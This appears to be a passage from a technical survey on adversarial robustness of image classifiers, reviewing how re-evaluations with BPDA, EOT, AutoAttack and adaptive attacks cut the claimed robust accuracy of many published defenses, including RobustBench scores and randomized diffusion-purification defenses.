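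**PixelDefend** cleans each image before an ordinary network classifies it, and its designers claimed 46% accuracy for this combination. They had ruled out an attack through the whole defense because the gradients vanish and the attack takes a lot of computation. BPDA avoids both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues didn't attack exactly the published system, because they used a related generative model that was available already trained. This probably made little difference, since the attack depends only on the cleaned image being similar to the input image.

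The original white-box attack on Defense-GAN differentiated through the entire search for a replacement image. Even with no limit on the perturbation, it caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest version of the defense and under 5% for the strongest, which suggested that the attack was broken. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, at an average distance of 0.0027 from the originals, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. The defense's imperfect search often removed these perturbations, and BPDA reduced the defense's accuracy only to 55%. Some of Defense-GAN's measured robustness therefore comes from its search not working as designed.

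LID failed in a different way. Its authors had attempted an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the finished defense, by adding the LID score to the attack's loss. It had no success, because following the gradient moves an image relative to its current neighbours, and those change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored LID altogether and generated highly confident mistakes on the plain classifier. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, almost the same as the 98% it passed among unmodified images. (Their detailed account gives 2% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, which is hard to square with the 5% at 0.031 in their summary, but the conclusion is the same.)

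The two papers whose claims held, the one by Mądry and colleagues and the one on cascade adversarial training, both trained on adversarial examples. The cascade method generates them on one network and uses them, along with quickly computed one-step examples, to train another. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, its accuracy is only about 15%, compared with more than 70% for the PGD-trained network. Its claim survived because its designers had run a strong attack and claimed only 16%. Holding up in a re-evaluation shows that the published number was reasonable, even if the defense is weak.

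### Thirteen defenses from 2018 to 2020

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no designers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, one third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. They re-evaluated thirteen defenses to find out whether this change had made robustness claims more accurate, and found that all thirteen were less robust than claimed. "Nearly all" slightly overstates the share in their own sample, since they record no explicit adaptive test for three of the thirteen.

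"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" takes its defenses from papers at three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each chosen because it clearly illustrated an idea. If two defenses seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the paper includes only one. It reports results for every defense initially selected, so none were dropped for being hard to break.

The table shows five of the defenses on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

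| Defense | Budget | Accuracy in the first evaluation (%) | Accuracy after re-evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, ordinary training | 8/255 | 13.1 | 0 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 |
| EMPIR | 0.1 first, then 0.031 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 8/255 | 35 | 15 |
| ME-Net, adversarial training | 8/255 | 50 | 32 |
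| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, separate classifier | 8/255 | 30 | 11 |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, detectors only | 8/255 | 55 | 37 |

(The first figures for ME-Net come from Tramèr and colleagues' reproduction of the original attack, which agreed with the published results. The figures for Asymmetrical Adversarial Training apply when the defense rejects 5% of legitimate images.)

The **k-Winners-Take-All** defense keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its designers chose this discontinuous operation to make gradients useless. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack, but not with black-box attacks that query the defended model. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, and the loss fluctuated without reliably increasing. When they plotted the loss along a random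 direction, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient describes only the stretch where it is computed, so the successful attack had to average over many nearby points.

**Ensemble Diversity** trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading their probabilities differently over the wrong classes. This should not mask gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected from the published results that the attacks had stopped too early. The original evaluation used ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and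 repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

The small steps also explain why PGD did worse in the original paper than a nearly identical attack that starts at the unmodified image. Ten steps of a tenth of the budget are just enough to move an entry from the centre of the allowed range to its edge, so an entry that starts at random on the side opposite the edge it needs to reach can't get there. Even if every step goes in the right direction, entries with uniformly random starts end up on average at only 75% of the budget.

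**EMPIR** combines three networks by majority vote, two of which store their weights and internal values at very low precision. The re-evaluation used a loss based on the networks' averaged probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD, compared with 40 in the original. It reduced accuracy to 1.5% with less than a third of the original perturbation bound, so the claimed 13.5% accuracy at a bound of 0.1 was far too high. The reason for the overestimate is less clear, because the original code already contained a substitute gradient similar to BPDA's, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't test whether the extra steps or the new loss made the difference.

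**ME-Net** had a much more careful first evaluation. Its designers used BPDA to handle the step that deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, restarted the attack several times, and designed two adaptive attacks. Both adaptive attacks were weaker than plain BPDA, which suggests they didn't suit the defense. The evaluation's main flaw was that it didn't average the gradient at each step over the random choice of deleted pixels, and restarts don't make up for that. Averaging made the attack stronger against both the ordinary and the adversarially trained versions, and reduced the latter's accuracy from 50% to 32%.

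**Asymmetrical Adversarial Training** trains one detector per class to recognize genuine members of that class. In one version, a separate classifier picks the label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to resist them, because its design was simple and its designers had written an attack specifically for it. After fooling the classifier, that attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier says "ship", a higher score from the "truck" detector doesn't help the attack. The new attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, pushing the classifier towards that class and then raising the same class's detector score. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The other version uses only the detectors, and its first evaluation failed because of the inconsistent loss described earlier.

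One of the other eight claims looked implausible before anyone had attacked the defense, which was based on a Fourier transform. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier work in which changing 25 pixels was enough to change how people classified an image. Their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a network with no defense.

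### Defenses combined with adversarial training

Several designers combined their defense with adversarial training and credited the defense with a gain in robust accuracy. Re-evaluations mostly removed the gain, and in some cases the combination did worse than adversarial training alone. This happened with thermometer encoding and with ME-Net, whose adversarially trained version had 32% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues report that the same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier. Mixup inference, which blends each test image with other images before classifying it, raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 42.5% to about 57% in its designers' adaptive test. The accuracy fell to 43.9% when the attack took the gradient through the blending step.

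Tramèr and colleagues blame weak attacks during training, as Athalye and colleagues did for thermometer encoding. ME-Net, for instance, was trained on examples from BPDA without averaging. Most of these comparisons are again between two upper bounds on robust accuracy. The result for k-Winners-Take-All is more convincing because its upper bound of 0.16% means the true robust accuracy is close to zero.

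Some of the added components may still have helped. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's preprocessing and attacked the bare classifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10% at 8/255, even though it hadn't been trained on adversarial examples. Training on incomplete, reconstructed images seems to have made it a little more robust. Tramèr and colleagues also say that they don't consider the techniques in the thirteen papers to be without merit.

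### How far the results generalize

Neither seven out of nine nor thirteen out of thirteen can be read as a failure rate for defenses in general. The 2018 study was complete within its scope, but it covered only one conference in one year and left out defenses with proofs. The 2020 study took one example of each idea, so a single unusual defense counted as much as a common approach with dozens of variants. Adversarial training has many variants, but plain versions hardly appear among the thirteen. The authors also looked for defenses that would teach something about attacks, and they chose at least one, k-Winners-Take-All, whose premise contradicted earlier findings.

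Peer review could bias the samples in the other direction, because all 22 papers in the two studies had been accepted at selective conferences, and the defenses that reviewers rejected may well have been worse. The studies do show that acceptance at such a conference was weak evidence for a claimed robust accuracy, and that a designer's own adaptive attack, as practised up to 2020, didn't make the claim reliable.

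The same few people did much of this work. Nicholas Carlini co-authored all four rounds, so the same habits or mistakes could affect each of them. The defense designers' responses are reassuring. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams before publishing and offered them code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams confirmed the results, and one didn't reply. Other researchers independently published a very similar attack on one of the thirteen defenses, and another group found nearly the same attack on Defense-GAN as Athalye and colleagues did.

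The designers of the 2018 input transformations told Athalye and colleagues that their defense might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it rebuilds images from patches. That may be true, but it concerns a different threat model. The attack reduced accuracy from over 60% to 0% when the attacker had this knowledge.

Designers could confirm these breaks by checking the adversarial images, but nobody can confirm a surviving claim in the same way, because failing to find a working attack doesn't prove that none exists. The 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network is the lowest accuracy a skilled team reached, so it is less certain than the zeros elsewhere in the same table.

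The same caution applies to the re-measured figures that stayed well above zero. For Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and used ten random starts. This lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so they doubt that further effort would lower it much more. For Mixup inference, they stopped at 43.9% accuracy because each run took a lot of computation, and they expect that more steps or repetitions would lower it further.

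## What do AutoAttack and RobustBench scores show?

Designing an attack for one defense takes time and expertise, and the results depend on who designs it. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, so they combined four attacks into AutoAttack and used the same settings for every model. They recommended it as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published models so readers can compare them.

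### Four attacks with fixed settings

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD). Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size that the user has to choose. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps, so running it for longer doesn't make up for a poor choice. APGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed set, then shortens them when they stop reliably increasing the loss.

APGD's first step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since. After each halving, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the step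 size starts at 16/255 and shrinks to 0.125/255 if every check through step 93 halves it.

Adaptive steps strengthen the attack only modestly. On the 43 models used to compare losses, accuracy with cross-entropy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD variant that most often did best. Switching to the DLR loss made a much larger difference. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on defenses that mask gradients, where a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best.

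AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy, then with a targeted version of the DLR loss, which increases as one wrong class's logit rises relative to the true class's. The targeted attack takes 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so the attack tries them all, but on ImageNet it tries nine of 999. Targeting one class at a time can make the attack much stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 48.41% after five untargeted runs and 35.93% after nine targeted runs.

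The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards it. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it still works when the softmax is saturated. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can find adversarial examples that the other three miss because of gradient masking.

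An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it, the same rule as in attack bundling. The table gives the percent accuracy of four networks under each attack alone and under all four combined.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
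| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For the two networks of Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack comes within 0.3 percentage points of the combined result. Results vary much more between attacks on the other two networks. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB finds no adversarial examples and leaves accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while the attack that doesn't use gradients lowers accuracy the most.

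### How far the claimed accuracies fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The median reduction was about four points. The largest was for an MNIST defense, whose accuracy fell from a claimed 64.25% to 0%. The remaining model had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with a claimed 52.81% that its designers had measured using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

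A reduction of a few points, such as the three for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, would be expected if the original attack used too few steps or restarts. A reduction of 30 points means that the original attack hardly tested the defense. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may be sampling error. The sample also leaves out teams that didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, and their evaluations may have been worse.

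### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixes the norm and budget for each leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the budgets are 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. On ImageNet, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255. The attacker knows the whole model, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the model designers' results.

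RobustBench's rules exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that draw random numbers, or that solve an optimization problem for each image. These features can make standard attacks fail without making a model robust. BPDA may overcome zero gradients, but it requires choosing a suitable substitute function for each defense, which is hard to standardize. Randomness also changes the definition of robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores to a benchmark open to every defense, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test for the excluded classifiers appears.

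The rules don't exclude every model on which AutoAttack works poorly, so the software also warns when its result may be unreliable. When it does, the maintainers run adaptive attacks. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attack results for any model. The leaderboard lists both accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest from any accepted evaluation. For k-Winners-Take-All, these are 18.50% and 7.40%.

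### Adversarial training and its objective

Most models on the leaderboard use some form of adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues described as a min-max problem. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on each training image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, for each batch of images, the computer runs a few steps of PGD with the weights fixed, then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

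For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers the true class's score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training is ordinary training with every score reduced by that amount. The earlier example, with weights $(3,-2,1)$, had a score of 1.5 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.20. At $\epsilon=0.3$, the worst-case score is $-0.3$ and the loss is 0.85. Doubling all the weights would reduce the ordinary loss to 0.05 but raise the adversarial loss to 1.04. Adversarial training therefore can't lower the loss on this input by scaling up the weights, as ordinary training can, and has to change their relative sizes.

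At test time, an adversarially trained network is usually an ordinary deterministic network with usable gradients, so it satisfies RobustBench's rules and AutoAttack works well on it. Adversarial training dominates RobustBench partly because those rules exclude many competing defenses. But it also led among the models that Croce and Hein tested before the rules existed, and several competing models with higher reported accuracy turned out to be less robust than Mądry and colleagues' original network.

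### Scaling and the best current scores

More training data and larger networks account for much of the later progress. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in early April 2026, the best known robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network was 44.04%. A 2019 method that added unlabelled images reached 59.53%, and a 2023 network trained with 50 million additional synthetic images reached 70.69%.

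In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. They used the formulas to choose more efficient combinations of these factors, and their best network raised the record by about three points. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly with further scaling and level off at 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy on the same perturbed images. The 90% figure extrapolates 16 points beyond their best network, and a different training method could follow a different curve.

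Their network still leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at 73.71%. It used 300 million synthetic images, which the leaderboard doesn't count as extra data. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard from the same time has a top score of 42.66%, for a 2023 network with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

The best ImageNet score is less certain. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists RobustBench's top ImageNet model at 62.12% under AutoAttack. That model uses MeanSparse, an added component that flattens small variations in a network's internal values. Adaptive attacks have lowered the scores of other MeanSparse models by two to three points, so this score is probably too high as well. But *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the previous $\ell_\infty$ record by 11.4% with a network trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion images. The leading score was then just under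 60%, so the new one would be about 71%, well above any in Bunzel's list.

According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard may therefore miss later progress that nobody has submitted.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy robust models lose. He compared 186 RobustBench models with "vanilla" networks, which are trained without adversarial examples. One baseline is the best result on Papers with Code, a website that collects published scores. Another is a vanilla network with the same architecture, or with a similar one if no figure exists for the same one. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets.

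| Leaderboard | Best vanilla network | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | −12.01 (98) | −7.59 (96) | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | −7.71 (20) | −3.50 (20) | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | −29.47 (38) | −17.47 (38) | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | −17.88 (30) | −8.52 (30) | −8.52 (30) |

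The accuracy gap between an adversarially trained network and the best vanilla network is useful to someone choosing among all available classifiers, but it overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. The best vanilla networks often have newer architectures, and some were trained on huge external image datasets. Comparing networks with the same architecture gives a better estimate of the training method's effect.

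The CIFAR-100 figure for similar architectures seems to contain an error. Bunzel puts a network with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. He gives that accuracy for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, an easier task. A common vanilla network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average of −13.96 is therefore a better guide, though it covers only ten models.

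None of these baselines was trained on the same data as the robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million more images. To isolate the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy, someone would have to train the same network on the same images without the attack. Its clean accuracy would probably be higher than 94.78%.

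Whether robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If the best standard CIFAR-10 network, with 99.5% clean accuracy, misclassified every attacked image, Bartoldson and colleagues' network would make fewer errors overall once more than about 7% of inputs were adversarial.

### Which comparisons a score supports

AutoAttack scores are most reliable for comparing ordinary, deterministic, adversarially trained networks under the same norm and budget. Stronger attacks have hardly changed such scores. When AutoAttack's designers added another attack, MultiTargeted, on 11 CIFAR-10 entries, accuracy fell by at most 0.13 points. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, but doesn't say by how much.

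Two networks allow a stricter check of AutoAttack because their designers can prove a lower bound on their robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so AutoAttack overestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. For the other, an MNIST network, the figures are 93.96% and 93.32%. The designers trained both networks to make such proofs possible, and AutoAttack may be less accurate on other networks.

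Even among similar networks, a small difference in score is weak evidence that one is more robust. With 10,000 test images, a score near 74% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this because all the models are tested on the same images. Scores also depend on the whole training setup, including the network's size and training data, so a higher score doesn't show that one training method is better.

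A score is much weaker evidence for a new mechanism, even one that meets RobustBench's rules. The table shows four cases where designers added a component to an already robust network. One of these components, the neural ODE block, passes the network's internal values through a differential equation.

| Added component | Dataset | AutoAttack (%) | Best known (%) | Original network, best known (%) |
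|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | CIFAR-10 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | CIFAR-10 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |

Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to add one to five points of robust accuracy. BPDA removed the gain from MeanSparse, and perturbations computed on the original network removed the gain from the neural ODE block. No evidence remains that the components help, but comparing these results can't prove that they do harm, because attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

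*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% on CIFAR-10, higher than any score on the leaderboard, but the same caution applies. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares each image to typical examples of each class. He acknowledges that this layer obfuscates gradients, and he tested it with attacks on two substitute models followed by Square Attack. The layer also computes some of its typical examples from the other images in the same batch, so an image's label can depend on which images accompany it. An attacker who controlled several images in a batch could therefore use attacks that aren't covered by testing one image at a time.

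A lead at one budget may not hold at another. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% labels only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 92.80% for the bilateral network, which is therefore 48 points ahead at a budget of zero. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduces the bilateral network's accuracy to 29.35%, below the other network's certified accuracy. Readers can't tell from the two leaderboard scores at 8/255 where between these budgets the order reverses.

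## Why are randomized and purifying defenses often overestimated?

RobustBench excludes classifiers that draw random numbers at test time, so the designers of these classifiers have to decide how to attack them and how to count successful attacks. Either decision can inflate the reported robust accuracy. Purifying defenses, which clean images before classification, are often random too, and they can make the gradients that an attack follows unreliable.

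### Several scores for one random classifier

A random classifier can give the same perturbed image different labels on different draws, so it gives the correct label with some probability. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) therefore defines a random classifier as a function from images to probability distributions over labels. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a fixed set of adversarial examples is then no longer meaningful, because an image that fools the classifier on one draw may not fool it on the next.

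Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier labels a given perturbed image correctly on a fresh draw of its randomness. On average, the image contributes $p$ to robust accuracy. If any error in $N$ independent draws counts as a failure, the image passes with probability $p^N$. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) uses this formula to show how repeated attempts help an attacker. If the image fails only when all $N$ draws are wrong, it passes with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The table gives these scores, in percent, for ten draws, along with the chance that at least six are correct.

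| $p$ | Average | Never wrong | Correct at least once | Correct at least six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 34.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 0.6 | 99.99 | 63.3 |
| 0.3 | 30 | <0.01 | 97.2 | 4.7 |

The average is the right score for an attacker who gets one attempt. "Never wrong" suits an attacker who can resubmit the same image, as a spammer can, but for any $p$ below 1 this score tends to zero as the number of attempts grows. "Correct at least once", which Athalye and colleagues used in their ten-draw tests, favours the defense most. A successful break under this rule is therefore very convincing, but the rule would give a poor estimate of robust accuracy. The last column scores a majority vote, which is a different classifier from a single draw.

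The same rule should apply to clean accuracy. A classifier that labels an unmodified image correctly 99% of the time has only a 90% chance of labeling it correctly in all of ten draws.

Drawing the random numbers once and keeping them would make resubmission useless, but would reveal the draw to a white-box attacker.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked a randomized defense that cleans ImageNet images with a diffusion model, and the measured accuracy depended heavily on the scoring rule. They started with 64 images that the defense classified correctly and ran 100 steps of PGD with EOT at 8/255. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the run, but only 14.1% of the images stayed correctly classified through every step.

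### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a randomized defense called Ensemble everything everywhere. They claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also showed that an attack starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat", with no limit on the perturbation, produced cat-like features. This suggested that the network had useful gradients and relied on the same features as people.

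The defense makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adding random noise before and after scaling each copy back to full size. One network processes all the copies together, and small linear classifiers attached to several of its layers each produce a set of logits. A rule called CrossMax combines these logits by subtracting each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracting each class's highest resulting score from that class's scores. The final score for a class is its $k$-th highest across the layers, with $k=3$ in the released code.

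A small example with three layers, two classes and $k=2$ shows how CrossMax can mask gradients.

| Layer | Logits (cat, dog) | After the first subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2 | 0, −3 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 0, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 9 | −8, 0 |

The second subtraction changes nothing, because the highest score in each class is already 0. The second-highest scores are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is cat. Averaging the original logits would give dog, because of the extreme value in layer 3. CrossMax thus limits the influence of any one layer, but the result depends only on layer 2. Raising layer 1's dog logit from 2 to 6 would change the answer to dog, even though the gradient with respect to that logit is zero.

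Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its official code and attacked it at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table gives their corrected results, which replace those from a first version that used a faulty attack. Each figure is the percentage accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

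| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| With transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the noise, but it still had to follow gradients through CrossMax. For the next attack, Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, computed perturbations on this modified model, and tested them on the real defense. This removed the masking and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points. If CrossMax had made the network robust, perturbations computed on the modified model should have failed against the real defense.

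EOT then reduced the remaining noise in the gradients. The final tuning used up to 400 steps and up to 100 random draws per gradient, and it replaced cross-entropy with a loss computed from the logits. The results don't separate the effects of these changes. In a smaller test on 32 images, the number of draws mattered a great deal, but using more than 100 brought no consistent improvement.

A second attack, which began as a separate evaluation by some of the same team, supports the result by reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to 13.8%. Like the first, it replaced CrossMax with a mean and used EOT, but it relied on APGD. It started with three times the allowed perturbation budget and reduced this to the allowed level during the run, which makes promising directions easier to find.

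With 100 images, the standard error is about three points, far too small to explain a fall from 61.8% to 11.3%. The re-evaluation doesn't cover the larger or adversarially trained versions behind the highest claims, because their weights weren't public. Some of the successful perturbations looked like the wrong class, so recognizable gradients are poor evidence of robustness. ME-Net had also shown both interpretable perturbations and low robust accuracy.

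### Random ensembles with a front end

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found an even larger gap with a much simpler design. They put a small denoising network, the front end, before a classifier with frozen weights and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of about $10^{-6}$. The front end hardly changes an image, so clean accuracy stays the same. It is fully differentiable and has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through a network.

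An ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. Adding the front end raised this to 88%, but BPDA with the identity as substitute brought it back to 0%. The front end had therefore masked the gradients without adding robustness. Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical errors that might explain the masking, but it isn't clear how such brief training causes it.

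Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced this single model's accuracy to 1%. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and picked one at random for every query, accuracy under Square Attack rose to 74%. Much of the difference probably arises because Square Attack compares each score with the best so far, so one lucky result on the weakest model can make later improvements on the others look like failures.

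The front end and the random choice protect against different attacks. Without front ends, the random ensemble's accuracy was 76% under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD. With front ends added, its accuracy was 70% under the combination of APGD with EOT and Square Attack, but 3% under BPDA.

The gap grew further when the classifiers behind the front ends were adversarially trained. The table gives the percent accuracy of these ensembles on 500 CIFAR-10 images at an attack budget of 8/255. The adaptive attack ran APGD on the classifiers without their front ends, then applied the perturbations to the whole defense.

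| Budget in adversarial training | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

AutoAttack reverses the order, giving the highest score to the ensemble that does worst under the adaptive attack. The difference between 90.8% and 18.2% far exceeds sampling error, since the 99% confidence intervals are ±2.5 and ±3.6 points.

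AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses contains only APGD with EOT. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack to it for these tests. They also complain that the software's warning about randomness is easy to miss.

Randomness alone didn't make AutoAttack fail. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different architectures, without front ends. For the ensemble trained at 2/255, the individual networks averaged 30% accuracy under PGD, while the random ensemble scored 64%. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over random draws, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%. Its failure on the other ensembles therefore required masking as well as randomness.

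### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion-based purification also combines randomness with gradients that are hard to use. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary network classifies the result. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffPure as the standard example. The idea is that the noise drowns out the perturbation and the diffusion model, trained on natural images, returns a natural image.

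The noise hides less of a perturbation than a per-pixel comparison suggests. With $\alpha=0.9$, it has a standard deviation of 0.32 per pixel value, about ten times the 0.03 that remains of an 8/255 perturbation after scaling. But a perturbation that uses the full budget on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.65 after scaling, which is about five times the noise's standard deviation along that direction, still 0.32. Whether the perturbation survives depends on the diffusion model, which is itself a neural network and may be open to attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers seldom restore the original input and more often smooth perturbations into consistent directions.

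*DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles to attacking a defense that purifies inputs with a diffusion model: vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to compute them, and the large amount of randomness. Memory is a problem because the diffusion model runs once per denoising step. An attacker can store only the image after each step and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but takes more time.

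Approximate gradients take less compute but are often poor. BPDA with the identity works well for JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes it as much less effective against diffusion models, which noticeably change even clean images. Räber and colleagues instead trained a separate network to imitate one diffusion purifier and used that network's gradients. Their attack at 8/255 left accuracy at 69%, compared with 68% without an attack, so the gradients were useless for the attack.

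### What corrected gradients changed

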